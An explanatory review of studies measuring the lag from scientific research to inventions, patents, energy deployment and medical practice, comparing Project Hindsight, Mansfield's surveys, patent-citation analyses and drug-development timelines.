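A 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine comparing the two studies defends Hindsight's shorter window by pointing out that its events became scarcer further back in time. If many relevant events lay just outside the window, one might expect the count to rise towards its edge. This argument is fairly good for mature weapons but weaker for new kinds of technology, where the basic research can form a separate, older cluster, as the TRACES figures suggest. Engineers may also have forgotten some of their earlier sources, although the teams checked documents as well as memories.

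Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the NSF, raised a different objection. Hindsight's percentages weight every event equally, so the invention of the transistor counts for no more than a small improvement to a component. The project found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something, but one of them was the transistor and other solid-state devices, which changed electronics in many of the weapons. A count of events is therefore a poor guide to how much technology would have suffered without basic research.

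Hindsight's nine years is best read as roughly how long directed research took to contribute to an improved version of an existing weapon, and the 20 to 30 years in TRACES as the typical age of the basic research behind a new kind of product. However, TRACES's five hand-picked cases are too few to estimate that age precisely.

### Mansfield's surveys of firms

For *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield took the quicker approach of surveying companies. He asked 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The firms reported that 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have been substantially delayed, or never developed, without recent academic research. For products, the share was 27% in the drug industry and 1% in oil. The innovations that depended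 on this research were first introduced commercially about seven years after the academic finding, on average.

Mansfield repeated the exercise for 1986 to 1994 and published the results in 1998. The shares had risen to 15% of products and 11% of processes, and the average lag had fallen to about six years.

These figures are still among the best-known estimates of how quickly science reaches industry, but they cover only "recent" academic research, which Mansfield defined as research from the 15 years before an innovation's introduction. If a firm introduced a drug in 1980 that depended on a finding from 1950, the average would exclude the 30-year lag. The drug would not even count as dependent on academic research unless it also needed academic research from the previous 15 years.

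An average of six or seven years is unsurprising with a ceiling of 15, since lags spread evenly between zero and 15 years would average 7.5. The ten made-up lags used earlier to illustrate a distribution had a mean of 25 years, but the six under 15 years have a mean of just over six, almost exactly Mansfield's later result. His surveys are therefore consistent both with most science taking decades to reach industry and with it nearly always arriving within ten years.

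There was a practical case for the limit. Executives can probably say whether a product drew on a university finding from the past few years, but few could trace how it depended on the physics of the 1930s. Even for recent research, they had to imagine how development would have gone without it, and no record could confirm their answers.

Comparing the two surveys is more informative than either average alone, because Mansfield used the same kind of question and the same limit both times. Large firms seem to have relied on recent academic work somewhat more in the later period. The average lag fell from seven years to six, which may mean that firms were becoming faster or that the later sample contained more innovations from fields where science moves quickly into products. A one-year difference between averages of executives' estimates is weak evidence that lags were getting shorter.

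### Energy technologies from invention to the mass market

Mansfield stopped measuring when a product first went on sale. Energy researchers often need to know what happens after that, because a low-carbon technology has little effect on emissions until many people use it. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, compiled histories of technologies that supply or use energy. The time from invention to widespread commercial use ranged from about 20 years to almost 70.

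These lags are much longer than Mansfield's, even though they leave out the science. Most of the extra time comes from the later end point. After the silicon cell was invented, solar cells took 4 years to reach satellites and 61 years to supply about 1% of the world's electricity.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) measures the time from a technology's first prototype to its arrival on the market, and then the time until it has 1% of that market. Its examples range from LED lights to direct reduced iron, which steelmakers produce by removing oxygen from ore without melting it. Consumer products have been among the fastest. In *Clean Energy Innovation* (2020), the IEA puts the time from first prototype to mass market at 10 to 30 years for LEDs and lithium-ion batteries.

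It makes sense that small products would spread faster. A household can try an LED by replacing one bulb, and a manufacturer can sell millions of them and improve the design every year. A steelmaker has to build a plant to try a new process, and may already own a blast furnace that will last for decades. The average for a group of energy technologies therefore depends heavily on its mix of mass-produced goods and large industrial plants.

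The IEA's 1% threshold is explicit, but it comes early in a technology's spread. Ten years after passing it, solar power still supplied less than a tenth of world electricity. An estimate of when a technology will noticeably reduce emissions would have to add those years. The samples are also small, but the ranges are a reason not to expect a new energy technology to matter within a few years.

### Potter's 166 inventions

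Brian Potter's 2026 exercise with Claude, described earlier, covers a much earlier stage. It estimates how much sooner each of 166 inventions could have been made, counting from either the plausible or the straightforward date to the invention itself. Gross and colleagues start counting at the invention, so a technology could have a very short lag by Potter's measure and still take 70 years to come into wide use.

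The estimated delay for the aeroplane depends on when engines became light enough for flight. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* dates such engines to around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later, though people had dreamed of flying for far longer.

The wait was 50 years or less for 64% of the inventions when counted from the date they became plausible, and for 90% when counted from the date they became straightforward. For more than half of the inventions, the wait from the straightforward date was 10 years or less, according to extracts on (Roughly) Daily. Thirty inventions (18%) waited more than a century after first becoming plausible.

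Potter published the full prompt and Claude's answer for each invention, so anyone can check them for mistakes. He reviewed the longest gaps himself and found that several overstate the delay. According to Claude's answer, the dandy horse, a wooden two-wheeler without pedals, could have been built in antiquity. But it was not very practical, and a useful bicycle needed the better manufacturing of the late 19th century. The ballpoint pen on the list is John Loud's of 1888, which wrote badly and failed commercially. Claude's answers for both inventions included the caveat that a useful version would have had to come much later. The gap for the lift safety brake is also overstated, because the brake had little use before there was much demand for lifts.

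Other long waits are harder to explain. Potter thinks the safety pin and Blanchard's lathe for copying irregular shapes might have been useful much sooner if somebody had thought of them. General anaesthesia also came late, though perhaps partly because experimenting was dangerous. Hanaoka Seishu, the Japanese surgeon who developed it, crippled his mother and blinded his wife while working out the dose.

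Claims that an invention could have come earlier are easy to get wrong. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues that one has to check every part, material and manufacturing process, because a minor detail can make a device impossible or impractical. The blog had described the dandy horse as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, until Nick Szabo pointed out that it reportedly had brass bushings too. An AI model working through 166 inventions could easily miss such details. Most omissions would make an invention look possible earlier than it was, so the true waits are probably shorter than the estimates.

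The waits also became shorter over time. All 60 inventions on the list made after 1900 appeared within 50 years of their straightforward date, and 75% appeared within 10. For the other 106, the share within 50 years works out to about 85%. Of the 30 inventions that appeared more than a century after their plausible date, 29 were made before 1900. Potter concludes that inventors became better at noticing opportunities and acting on them, at least until 1970, when the list ends.

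That may be right, but some of the decline would have occurred anyway. A safety pin needs little more than wire, so it could have been invented centuries earlier. The transistor, which appeared in 1947, depended on a theory from the 1930s and could not have come much sooner. As inventions came to rely on newer components and theories, the possible waits became shorter, whether or not inventors were more alert. Potter found the longest average waits in medicine and the shortest in electronics, which fits this explanation, although the risks of medical experiments probably also lengthened the waits in medicine.

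Censoring exaggerates the trend further. Because the list ends in 1970, it can include a hundred-year wait that began in 1720 but not one that began in 1920, so it over-represents quickly adopted ideas among the recent ones.

Potter also looked at what had held each invention back. The last thing missing was far more often a technology than a scientific finding, as it was for the jet engine. On these estimates, faster science alone would have directly made only a minority of the inventions possible sooner. It might have helped with more of them indirectly because, as Potter notes, removing enough technological obstacles eventually exposes a scientific one.

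## How long papers wait to be cited in patents

Project Hindsight, TRACES and Mansfield's surveys each covered a limited number of innovations and relied heavily on people's memories or judgement. Patents provide far more data, because many of them cite scientific papers and both are dated, so economists can calculate millions of lags without interviewing anyone. The *science-to-patent lag* is the number of years between a paper's publication and a patent that cites it. Published averages range from under 4 years to 17, largely because researchers have counted different citations and tracked them for different lengths of time.

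### From a reference to a lag

A US patent can cite papers on its front page and in its main text. The front page lists documents that bear on whether the invention is new. The main text has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and it also cites papers, often to avoid describing a known method at length. Most studies have used only the front-page references because they are easier to extract.

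Patents' references to papers have no standard format and contain many mistakes. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2019), in *In-Text Patent Citations*, found a patent that named the wrong journal for a paper by one of its own inventors. Software therefore compares details such as the authors, year, journal and page numbers with a database of papers, and accepts a match if enough of them agree. Marx and Fuegi (2022), in *Reliance on science by inventors*, tested their program on 5,939 verified references. It found 78% of them, and 99.4% of its matches were correct. The missed references probably make some lags look too long, because if the program misses the first patent to cite a paper, it records a later one as the first.

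After matching patents to the papers they cite, a researcher subtracts the paper's year from the patent's. The patent's year may be the year of the application or the grant, which are often several years apart. The researcher can measure forward from each paper to the first patent that cites it, or backward from each patent to all the papers it cites.

A 1985 paper on a multi-touch tablet shows how much the measured lag depends on the end date. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that multi-touch took 22 years to become a product. One of the Apple patents that cite the 1985 paper was granted in August 2012, 27 years after the paper and five years after people could buy the technology.

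### Ahmadpoor and Jones's network of papers and patents

Most papers are never cited in patents, but some of them influence other papers that are. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured these indirect connections in *The Dual Frontier* (2017) by linking 4.8 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) explains their method.

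A paper has a distance of 1 if a patent cites it directly. It has a distance of 2 if no patent cites it but a patent cites a paper that cites it, and so on. A patent that cites a paper also has a distance of 1, and a patent that cites only that patent has a distance of 2. The small network below is a made-up example.

| Document | Year | What it cites | Distance | Years from paper to patent P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
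| Paper A | 1990 | – | 3 | 18 |
| Paper B | 1996 | Paper A | 2 | 12 |
| Paper C | 2001 | Paper B | 1 | 7 |
| Paper D | 1998 | – | No link | – |
| Paper E | 2004 | Paper D | No link | – |
| Patent P | 2008 | Paper C | 1 | – |
| Patent Q | 2012 | Patent P | 2 | – |

Papers A, B, C and D each have at least one citation, and all but D lead to a patent, so 75% of the cited papers are connected. Paper E is excluded because nobody has cited it. If a new patent cited paper B in 2015, B's distance would fall to 1, even though the patent came 19 years after the paper.

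In the real citation network, 80% of papers with at least one citation were connected to a patent through a chain of citations, and 61% of patents were connected back to a paper. The mean delay was 6.66 years when a patent cited a paper directly and about 20 years when the paper was six steps away. The five extra steps added about 13 years, or two to three years each, which is roughly how long scientists take to cite one another's work.

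Jones told Kellogg Insight that discoveries pay off within "a couple of decades", rather than 50 or 100 years. That fairly describes most links in the data, but the payoff is a patent application, which may come long before anyone uses the invention. The data are also biased towards shorter lags, because the papers begin in 1945 and the patents end in 2015. No lag could exceed 70 years, and only the oldest papers could have one close to that.

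The density of citation networks makes the 80% figure less impressive. If ten later papers cite each paper, any given paper has up to 100 papers two steps further on. Patents directly cite about 1.5% of all papers, according to figures that Cao and colleagues quote, so even if patents cited papers at random, they would probably cite one or two of those 100. That would give the original paper a distance of 3 or less. The average separation in Ahmadpoor and Jones's network was between two and four steps. An indirect link is therefore weak evidence that a paper contributed to an invention.

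Direct citations from patents to papers are more informative than indirect links. Patents that cited papers directly were 52% more likely than other patents to become highly cited, and the papers they cited were four times as likely to be among the most cited in their field. Poege et al. (2019) also found in *Science quality and the value of inventions* that patents were far more likely to cite highly cited papers, and that patents building on better science were more valuable. These patterns suggest that patent references are not mostly padding, though applicants may also search the literature more thoroughly when an invention is valuable.

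The distance also varied greatly between fields. Patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science were the most likely to cite papers, and those for things like locks and envelopes were the least likely. Mathematics papers were the least likely to be cited directly by a patent, but many were cited indirectly. When a theorem leads to a patent, the lag usually includes the time other scientists spent turning it into something an engineer could use.

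### Why the averages differ

WIPO's average of about 10 years from a paper to its first patent citation covers papers and patents from 1985 to 2022, but only papers that a patent had cited at least once. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2020) found nearly the same average for biomedicine, 9.55 years, by following 3.7 million papers published from 1980 to 1999 through 2012. That average covers only the 11% of papers that patents had cited (counting a paper once for each field it belonged to).

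Ahmadpoor and Jones's 6.66 years is shorter partly because they measured only to the patent application, which leaves out the patent office's examination time. Their figure also describes pairs of linked documents, whereas WIPO and Ke count each paper once. Counting pairs probably gives more weight to recent papers, because patents have more of them to cite.

The European Research Council's average of 3.7 years also counts only the time up to the patent application, but it is probably so short mainly because of censoring. Citations made after the data were collected are missing from the average. A project's papers can appear years after its funding starts, which leaves even less time for patents to cite them. Still, some papers had already waited 10 or 12 years to be cited, according to Science|Business.

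Ke's results allow a rough estimate of how much a short observation period shortens the measured wait. If waits follow a gamma distribution with Ke's mean and spread, an observer who watched every paper for ten years would record a mean of about 6 years, and one who watched for six years would record about 4. The council's figure of 3.7 years is therefore roughly what one would expect from watching ordinary biomedical papers for about six years. Companies may also have taken up the work of the council's researchers unusually quickly, but the figure is little evidence of that.

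The three-year figure in Adams and colleagues' study measures how quickly later scientific papers cited earlier ones, so it does not include the time until anyone applies for a patent. It is also a mode rather than a mean. The gamma distribution fitted to Ke's results has a mean of 9.55 years but a mode of only about 6.4.

Adams and colleagues also found that science from a given field spread twice as fast in some industries as in others. Science spread faster in industries with large research programmes and more slowly in fields where papers took longer to publish. For the same companies, the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Firms may learn of new science sooner because scientists compete to publish first, whereas patents appear more slowly.

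The lag for energy research falls between these figures. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) found that the average lag from a paper to a clean-energy patent had risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. This covers only the step from published science to a working design, not the decades that many energy technologies then need to reach the market.

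Cao and colleagues traced patent citations back to papers on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The papers were 10.5 years old on average when patents cited them. The same method gave 10 years for computer vision, 13 for language processing and 17 for artificial intelligence.

| Source | What the lag measures | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Paper to a later paper that cites it | About 3 (most common) |
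| European Research Council | Paper to a patent application that cites it, for recent projects | 3.7 (mean) |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Paper to the application for a patent that cites it | 6.66 (mean) |
| Perrons and colleagues | Paper to a clean-energy patent | About 5, rising to about 8 (mean) |
| Ke | Biomedical paper to its first patent citation | 9.55 (mean) |
| WIPO | Paper in any field to its first patent citation | About 10 (mean) |
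| Cao and colleagues | Patent back to the human-computer interaction papers it cites | 10.5 (mean) |

The best of these estimates is about 10 years for papers that patents eventually cite, because WIPO and Ke used large samples and followed many of the papers for decades. It is probably still too low, since even Ke could follow papers published in 1999 for only 13 years.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. WIPO found that Chinese papers waited no more than 8 years, on average, before foreign patents cited them, while American papers waited at least 9 years and 4 months. This doesn't necessarily mean that industry picks up Chinese science faster. WIPO cautions that China published far fewer papers in the 1980s and 1990s, so most Chinese papers are too recent to have a long lag.

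### Papers that wait for decades

Waits vary widely around the average. In Ke's study, the standard deviation, a measure of how far waits typically fall from the mean, was 5.5 years. Some patents cited papers published the same year. The longest wait was 32 years, the maximum the study could have recorded.

Anthony van Raan has studied *sleeping beauties*, papers that other scientists ignore for years and then begin to cite heavily. His *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) covers papers from 1980 to 1994 that averaged no more than one citation a year for ten years and at least five a year for the next ten. Those that were later cited in patents had waited an average of 13.7 years in physics, 12.4 in chemistry and 11.8 in engineering and computer science. A 1984 paper on the elasticity of polymer composites waited 29 years.

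Patents cited 16% of the sleeping beauties in physics and 29% of those in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of papers in general. Van Raan found this surprising, but sleeping beauties are by definition papers that eventually became well cited, and patents cite such papers much more often. A fairer comparison would be with papers that received as many citations without the delay.

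Such late recognition is rare. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, van Raan and Winnink (2019) estimated that a medical paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. Doubling the length of the sleep makes an awakening about ten times less likely. This supports the earlier point that it is usually reasonable to ignore any particular obscure finding.

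### How growth shortens backward lags

Growth in the number of papers also makes backward lags shorter than forward lags. The earlier formula for this effect is simpler if growth is steady.

Let g(τ) be the density of forward lags, meaning the relative frequency with which discoveries take τ years to reach a patent. Suppose that discoveries grow at a continuous rate r, so that the number made in year t is proportional to e^(rt). The patents of year s that draw on discoveries from τ years earlier are then proportional to

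e^(r(s − τ)) × g(τ) = e^(rs) × g(τ)e^(−rτ)

The factor e^(rs) is the same for every lag, so it has no effect on their relative frequency. The density of backward lags is therefore

b(τ) ∝ g(τ)e^(−rτ)

The term e^(−rτ) shrinks as the lag τ grows, so it removes a larger share of long lags than of short ones. With growth of 4% a year, there were a fifth as many discoveries 40 years ago as today, and two-thirds as many 10 years ago.

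To see how large the effect is, let the forward lags follow a gamma distribution with a shape of 4 and a mean of 20 years. This is the pattern that would result if every discovery had to pass through four stages in a row, each of random length and lasting five years on average. Its density is

g(τ) ∝ τ³e^(−τ/5)

Multiplying by e^(−rτ) gives

b(τ) ∝ τ³e^(−(1/5 + r)τ)

This is another gamma distribution with the same shape, but the average stage lasts 5/(1 + 5r) years instead of 5. The mean backward lag is four times that, or 20/(1 + 5r) years. With r = 0.04, it is about 16.7 years.

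| Growth in discoveries per year | Mean forward lag | Mean backward lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 years | 20 years |
| 3% | 20 years | 17.4 years |
| 4% | 20 years | 16.7 years |
| 10% | 20 years | 13.3 years |

The medical literature grew by about 3% a year between 1980 and 2008, according to van Raan and Winnink. At that rate, a backward study of these imaginary discoveries would understate the lag by more than two years. The error would be the same every year, so steady growth cannot create a false trend. Backward lags change only if forward lags change or the growth rate changes.

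Repeat citations of the same paper can cancel this effect by raising the backward average. Cao and colleagues measured lags in both directions. Papers published before 2000 waited an average of 10.4 years for their first patent citation, almost the same as the backward average of 10.5 years. The backward average should have been lower because the field had grown quickly, but it includes every patent that cites a paper, while the forward average includes only the first. The 1985 multi-touch paper has 708 patent citations, many of which came long after the first.

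### Whether the wait is getting longer

Several studies suggest that patents are citing older papers than they used to, including in clean energy. Cao and colleagues cite Marx and Fuegi's earlier finding that the average age of papers cited in patents rose from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018. In their own data on human-computer interaction, Cao and colleagues found that the median rose from around 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014.

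Some of the increase in backward lags in human-computer interaction was inevitable. The data begin in 1980, so the longest lag they could show was nine years for a patent from 1989 and 34 years for one from 2014. Backward lags will rise in any young field as it accumulates old papers.

This does not explain the trend for science as a whole, which had plenty of old papers to cite in the 1990s. Slower growth in the number of papers could have contributed, but its effect is far too small to be the main cause. With the same kind of gamma distribution, growth would have had to fall from about 23% a year to zero to raise the backward mean from 8 years to 15, so patents do seem to be citing older papers.

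This could mean that industry is taking longer to use new science, but digital archives have also made old papers easier to find, and applicants may be listing more background material than they used to. Looking only at the newest paper each patent cites helps distinguish these explanations, because citing more old papers wouldn't change its age. Cao and colleagues found that this age also rose, from less than 5 years in 1989 to around 10 in 2011, before falling slightly. That favours a real slowdown in human-computer interaction, although the field's youth affects this measure too.

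Studies of late-recognised papers suggest instead that waits have shortened, but the evidence from van Raan's chemistry sample is weak. The average wait for a first patent citation in that sample fell from 14.7 years for papers from 1980 to 1982 to 10.1 years for those from 1992 to 1994. However, van Raan could observe the older papers for over 30 years and the newer ones for only about 20. If the waits follow a gamma distribution, that difference alone would lower the average by about two years. The rest of the fall could easily be due to chance, because each group had fewer than 20 papers and individual waits varied widely.

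Van Raan and Winnink found that a growing share of medical sleeping beauties were cited in a patent before other scientists began citing them. This is better evidence because it compares two events in the history of the same paper, so it depends less on how long the researchers tracked citations. It suggests that inventors are getting better at spotting neglected findings, but only within a very unusual group of papers.

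WIPO also finds that patents are citing other patents sooner. In 1988, inventors took 12% longer to cite foreign patents than domestic ones, but by 2020 the gap had almost disappeared. These averages include only citations made within five years, so they are useful for comparing periods but don't show changes among slower citations. They also measure how fast inventors learn of each other's work, which can speed up even if turning science into inventions does not.

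The science cited in patents has therefore probably become older, but it is unclear whether new papers wait longer to be cited than they used to. A better test would compare papers published in different years by the share that patents cited within ten years. That would give every paper the same amount of time and include those that no patent had cited.

### What a patent citation proves

Applicants have legal reasons to cite papers they never used. Under US law, everyone involved in an application must disclose any document they know of that is relevant to whether the invention can be patented, even if they found it after completing the invention. If they don't, a court may refuse to enforce the patent. Bryan and colleagues explain that applicants need not disclose a paper that only gave them a useful tool or kept them from pursuing an approach that wouldn't work. Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro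 and Dorta-González (2025), in *Linking Science and Industry*, point out that applicants also have a reason to cite as little as possible, because earlier work limits what they can claim as new.

Patent examiners also add references, and in Cao and colleagues' data the papers they added were 6 years old on average, compared with 11.8 years for those added by applicants. But examiners supply only around 5% of front-page references to papers, according to a study that Bryan and colleagues cite. At that rate, leaving out their references would raise the average lag by about 0.3 years. Examiners are a much bigger problem for citations between patents, where they add nearly half the references.

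Cao and colleagues summarise interviews in which 36 inventors rated 44% of the scientific references in their patents as important or very important and another 34% as background. Ke reports from the same research that 30% of patents inspired by science cited no papers on the front page. An average lag calculated from citations therefore includes many papers that made little difference and misses some that were essential.

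References in a patent's main text are probably a better guide to what inventors used than those on its front page. Only 24% of the papers that Bryan and colleagues found on front pages also appeared in the text of the same patent, and only 31% of those in the text appeared on the front page. They also found that when inventors had described a biotechnology invention in a scientific paper, the works cited in that paper appeared 68% to 138% more often in the patent's text than on its front page. Companies whose research managers said they relied on public science also cited more of it in the text. In their 2020 working paper, Marx and Fuegi found that ignoring in-text references made inventions look less dependent on science than they were.

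Some of these doubts don't apply when inventors cite their own papers, because they certainly knew about the research. By 2018, the average lag in human-computer interaction was under 6.3 years when a patent cited its own inventor's paper and over 14.6 years otherwise. Part of this difference may be the time other people need to notice a finding and understand how to use it. But many of the self-citations came from companies such as Microsoft and Xerox, whose researchers may have been working on products from the start.

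Many uses of science never involve a patent. WIPO mentions consulting by academics and partnerships between universities and companies. Earlier work that Ke cites found that patents refer to more than 10% of papers in biotechnology but less than 2% of those in medicine and general surgery. Surgical research can help patients as soon as surgeons change how they operate, so it can be useful even if patents rarely cite it. In Ke's own data, patents cited 14% of the most basic papers and 5% of the most clinical ones. Patents also cited the basic papers sooner, probably because companies can patent a molecule more easily than a better way of treating patients.

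A patent does not guarantee a product. Robert Dicke, for example, patented an infrared maser but did not build it. First use can also come long after a patent. Some applicants sought CRISPR patents more than a decade before regulators approved a treatment. The 10-year average therefore measures the time to a patent, which may come many years before the technology, or after it, as Apple's multi-touch patent did.

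## From laboratory finding to medical practice

Researchers register trials, regulators approve drugs and expert bodies publish guidelines, all on known dates. These records help show when a finding begins to help patients, which patent citations do not. The best-known lag figure, 17 years, also comes from medicine. *Transforming the practice of medicine through team science*, for example, gives it as the average time from a biomedical discovery to its use in clinical practice, but the studies behind the figure measured other things.

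### Where the 17 years came from

Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), estimated that original research takes 17 years to reach practice. As Slote Morris and colleagues explain, they added together results from studies of different stages. They did not follow any piece of research from start to finish. One of the studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage, which makes the total 17 to 23 years.

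Grant and colleagues (2003) examined five advances in the care of newborn babies. They started with recent papers on each advance and traced the papers those cited, then the papers cited by those, and so on for four generations. The four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which keeps premature babies' lungs open, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for each of the other three. The mean and median are both 17 years, but these figures depend on the decision to stop at four generations, because a fifth would have lengthened every lag.

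In a book on the drug industry, Wratschko (2009) gave a range of 10 to 17 years from a drug's discovery to its sale, with a mean of 12.

A 2008 study of the returns on British heart research also used a lag of 17 years. Hanney and colleagues point out that this was the average lag for all the research cited in clinical guidelines. That average includes late trials that finished shortly before the guideline appeared, so it is shorter than the full path from the first discovery. The health benefits alone gave a return of 9% a year with the 17-year lag, but would have given 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

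The agreement on 17 years is therefore mostly a coincidence. The rest of the 23 papers that Slote Morris and colleagues reviewed are even harder to combine. In one, the time from a conference abstract on a cancer drug to the full paper averaged nine months. In another, the time from the enabling science to a drug's arrival on the market averaged 28 years. Only Balas and Boren followed research until doctors were using it, and hardly anyone had measured the early stages of basic research. Slote Morris and colleagues concluded that a single average for medicine is not possible and probably not desirable.

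### How long celebrated treatments took

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Alexiou and colleagues (2008) dated the start and end of each treatment's path instead of adding up stages. From papers published between 1990 and 2004 and cited at least 1,000 times, they identified 32 treatments that at least one paper had claimed were effective. They then traced each treatment back to the first paper or patent describing how to make or isolate it. Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research* quotes their results at length.

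The median time from first description to the influential paper was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. Counting from the first description of any drug in the same class raised the median to 27 years.

Later research contradicted or weakened the claims for 13 of the 32 treatments, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hard Road for Medical Treatments* (2008). These 13 had a median lag of 44 years, compared with about 17 for the others. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s credited them with implausibly large benefits. Their lags show how old a substance was when somebody made a new claim for it, which has little to do with how long a treatment takes to develop. The 17-year median is more informative, but it comes from only 19 treatments, whose lags ranged from 4 to 50 years.

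The 221-year spread that Slote Morris and colleagues report for the middle half of cases also comes from this study, and measures the time from a treatment's first description to its first use for the specific purpose. It is almost certainly the full range, because a treatment's first use for a purpose normally comes before the famous paper about that use, and three-quarters of the famous papers appeared within 44 years of the first description.

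The 1,000-citation rule also makes the sample unusual. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a bioethics blog post, objects that the rule favours treatments for common diseases. Bone marrow transplants, antibodies for cancer and genetically engineered proteins are missing, although they are among the clearest successes of laboratory research. It is hard to say whether including them would have raised or lowered the median. The rule also excludes treatments that failed before anyone ran a large trial.

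An earlier study, which Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues cite, followed 101 papers published in major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983 that claimed discoveries with clear medical promise. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those treatments was widely used. A few more may have succeeded since, but most had led to none within two decades.

### How mature a field is before its drugs win approval

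All these lags depend on somebody's choice of a founding paper. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, replaced that judgement with a formula. They took the 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014 and identified the *target* of each, which is usually the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. They then counted the papers on that target in PubMed, a database of medical research, and fitted a curve to the running total N:

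log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here L is the number of papers the field will eventually produce, r sets how fast it grows, and t₀ is the midpoint of its growth. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale. McNamee and colleagues define the field's *initiation* as the point where growth speeds up most, and consider the field *established* at the point where growth slows down most. These points fall 1.32/r years before and after t₀.

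In a field that will eventually produce 10,000 papers, initiation comes at about the 7th paper and establishment at about the 1,400th. "Established" means that the early explosive growth has ended, although most of the papers are still to come.

The curve fitted the targets of 102 drugs. Their median times from initiation were:

| Event | Years after initiation |
|---|---|
| Field established | 25 |
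| First clinical trial of the drug | 28 or 29 |
| FDA approval | 36 |

Ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis, matches the median of 36 years. Research on its target began to grow rapidly in 1976, when geneticists were starting to look for the gene that causes the disease, and the FDA approved the drug in 2012.

Much of the difference between 36 years and other estimates comes from when each study starts counting. McNamee and colleagues cite a study of first-of-their-kind drugs that counted from key publications and found a median of 22 years to approval. For the drugs in both studies, the formula put initiation an average of 12 years before the key publication, because it includes the research that made the key discovery possible.

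None of the 102 drugs won approval before its field was established. Drugs that entered trials after that point took 8.5 years on average to reach approval, compared with 11.5 years for those that entered earlier. McNamee and colleagues suggest that trials go more smoothly once scientists understand the biology.

That is plausible, but the three-year difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample includes only drugs approved between 2010 and 2014. The typical field in the sample became established around 2000. In such a field, a sampled drug that entered trials before 2000 must have taken more than ten years to win approval, while one that entered later could have taken much less. This would produce a gap even if a field's maturity had no effect on trials. The sample also contains no failed drugs, so it cannot show whether drugs that enter trials before their field is established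 fail more often.

The finding that most of the time passes before trials begin is better supported. In a companion study of cancer drugs, *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, McNamee and Ledley found an average of 41 years from initiation to approval, of which trials took only 6.2. They conclude that speeding up the early science could shorten the timeline more than speeding up trials could. On the median figures, halving the time before trials would save about 14 years, compared with about 4 for halving the time from first trial to approval. But the curve only counts papers, so a field could look established sooner if scientists simply published more, without anyone understanding the biology better.

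### Dating the steps in between

Knowing only the total lag is little help in shortening it, so Hanney and colleagues dated the steps in between. They began with a model by Trochim and colleagues that traces the path through a long series of process markers, which are events that researchers can define and date. Collecting dates for all of them proved impractical, so Hanney and colleagues chose a smaller set of "calibration points", such as the start of a trial, the first review of the evidence or a national policy. They arranged these on parallel tracks for laboratory research, human research, policy and clinical practice, because work on one track often continues after work on the next has begun.

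The researchers count a step as lasting until the next one starts, whether or not its own work has finished. One example is their study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery that can burst and kill without warning. An ultrasound scan can find an aneurysm in time for surgery.

| Step | Year | Years until the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers define screening as something to test, and studies in people begin | 1983 | 1 |
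| A larger study in one community begins | 1984 | 5 |
| The first randomised trial begins | 1989 | 14 |
| The first review of the research appears | 2003 | 5 |
| The government adopts a national policy | 2008 | 1 |
| National screening begins | 2009 | – |

The whole path took 26 years. Some dates in the table were calculated from the lengths of the steps, and Hanney and colleagues say that some of their figures are estimates.

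Starting the randomised trial in 1989, before the community study reported in 1991, saved two years. The 14 years after 1989 are harder to shorten, because a screening trial has to continue until enough people have died of burst aneurysms to show whether screening prevents such deaths. The five years between the review and the policy look more like waiting, although officials presumably spent part of them working out how to fund and staff screening.

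The method shows where the time went, but finding out why takes more detailed records. A study of American AIDS trials from 1986 to 1996, included in Slote Morris and colleagues' review, separates time spent working from time spent waiting more clearly. The median trial took 2.6 years from registration to completion. Researchers then took another 1.4 years to submit a paper, and journals took 0.8 years to publish it. Trials with negative results took longest to be published, and most of the extra delay came after the trial ended.

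Hanney and colleagues' other cases suggest that drugs are not especially slow by medical standards. The two drugs took 20 and 23 years to go from discovery to widespread use in Britain. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, took 49 years for depression, even though nobody needed a licence to offer it. Ten of those years came after the first policy statement, partly because there was too little money to train therapists.

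### From drug target to approval

A new drug usually begins with research on a target. Chemists then spend about 4.5 years looking for a molecule that acts on it before *preclinical* testing in cells and animals begins. Preclinical work takes another three to five years. These estimates come from *Literature review on time lags in areas relevant to the private sector* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015), which compared nine studies of drug development. The studies differ mostly because they measure from different starting points. The mean time to approval or launch was 8.1 years from the first trial, 9.5 from the patent application, 12.5 from the start of preclinical work and 24.4 from the discovery that made the drug possible.

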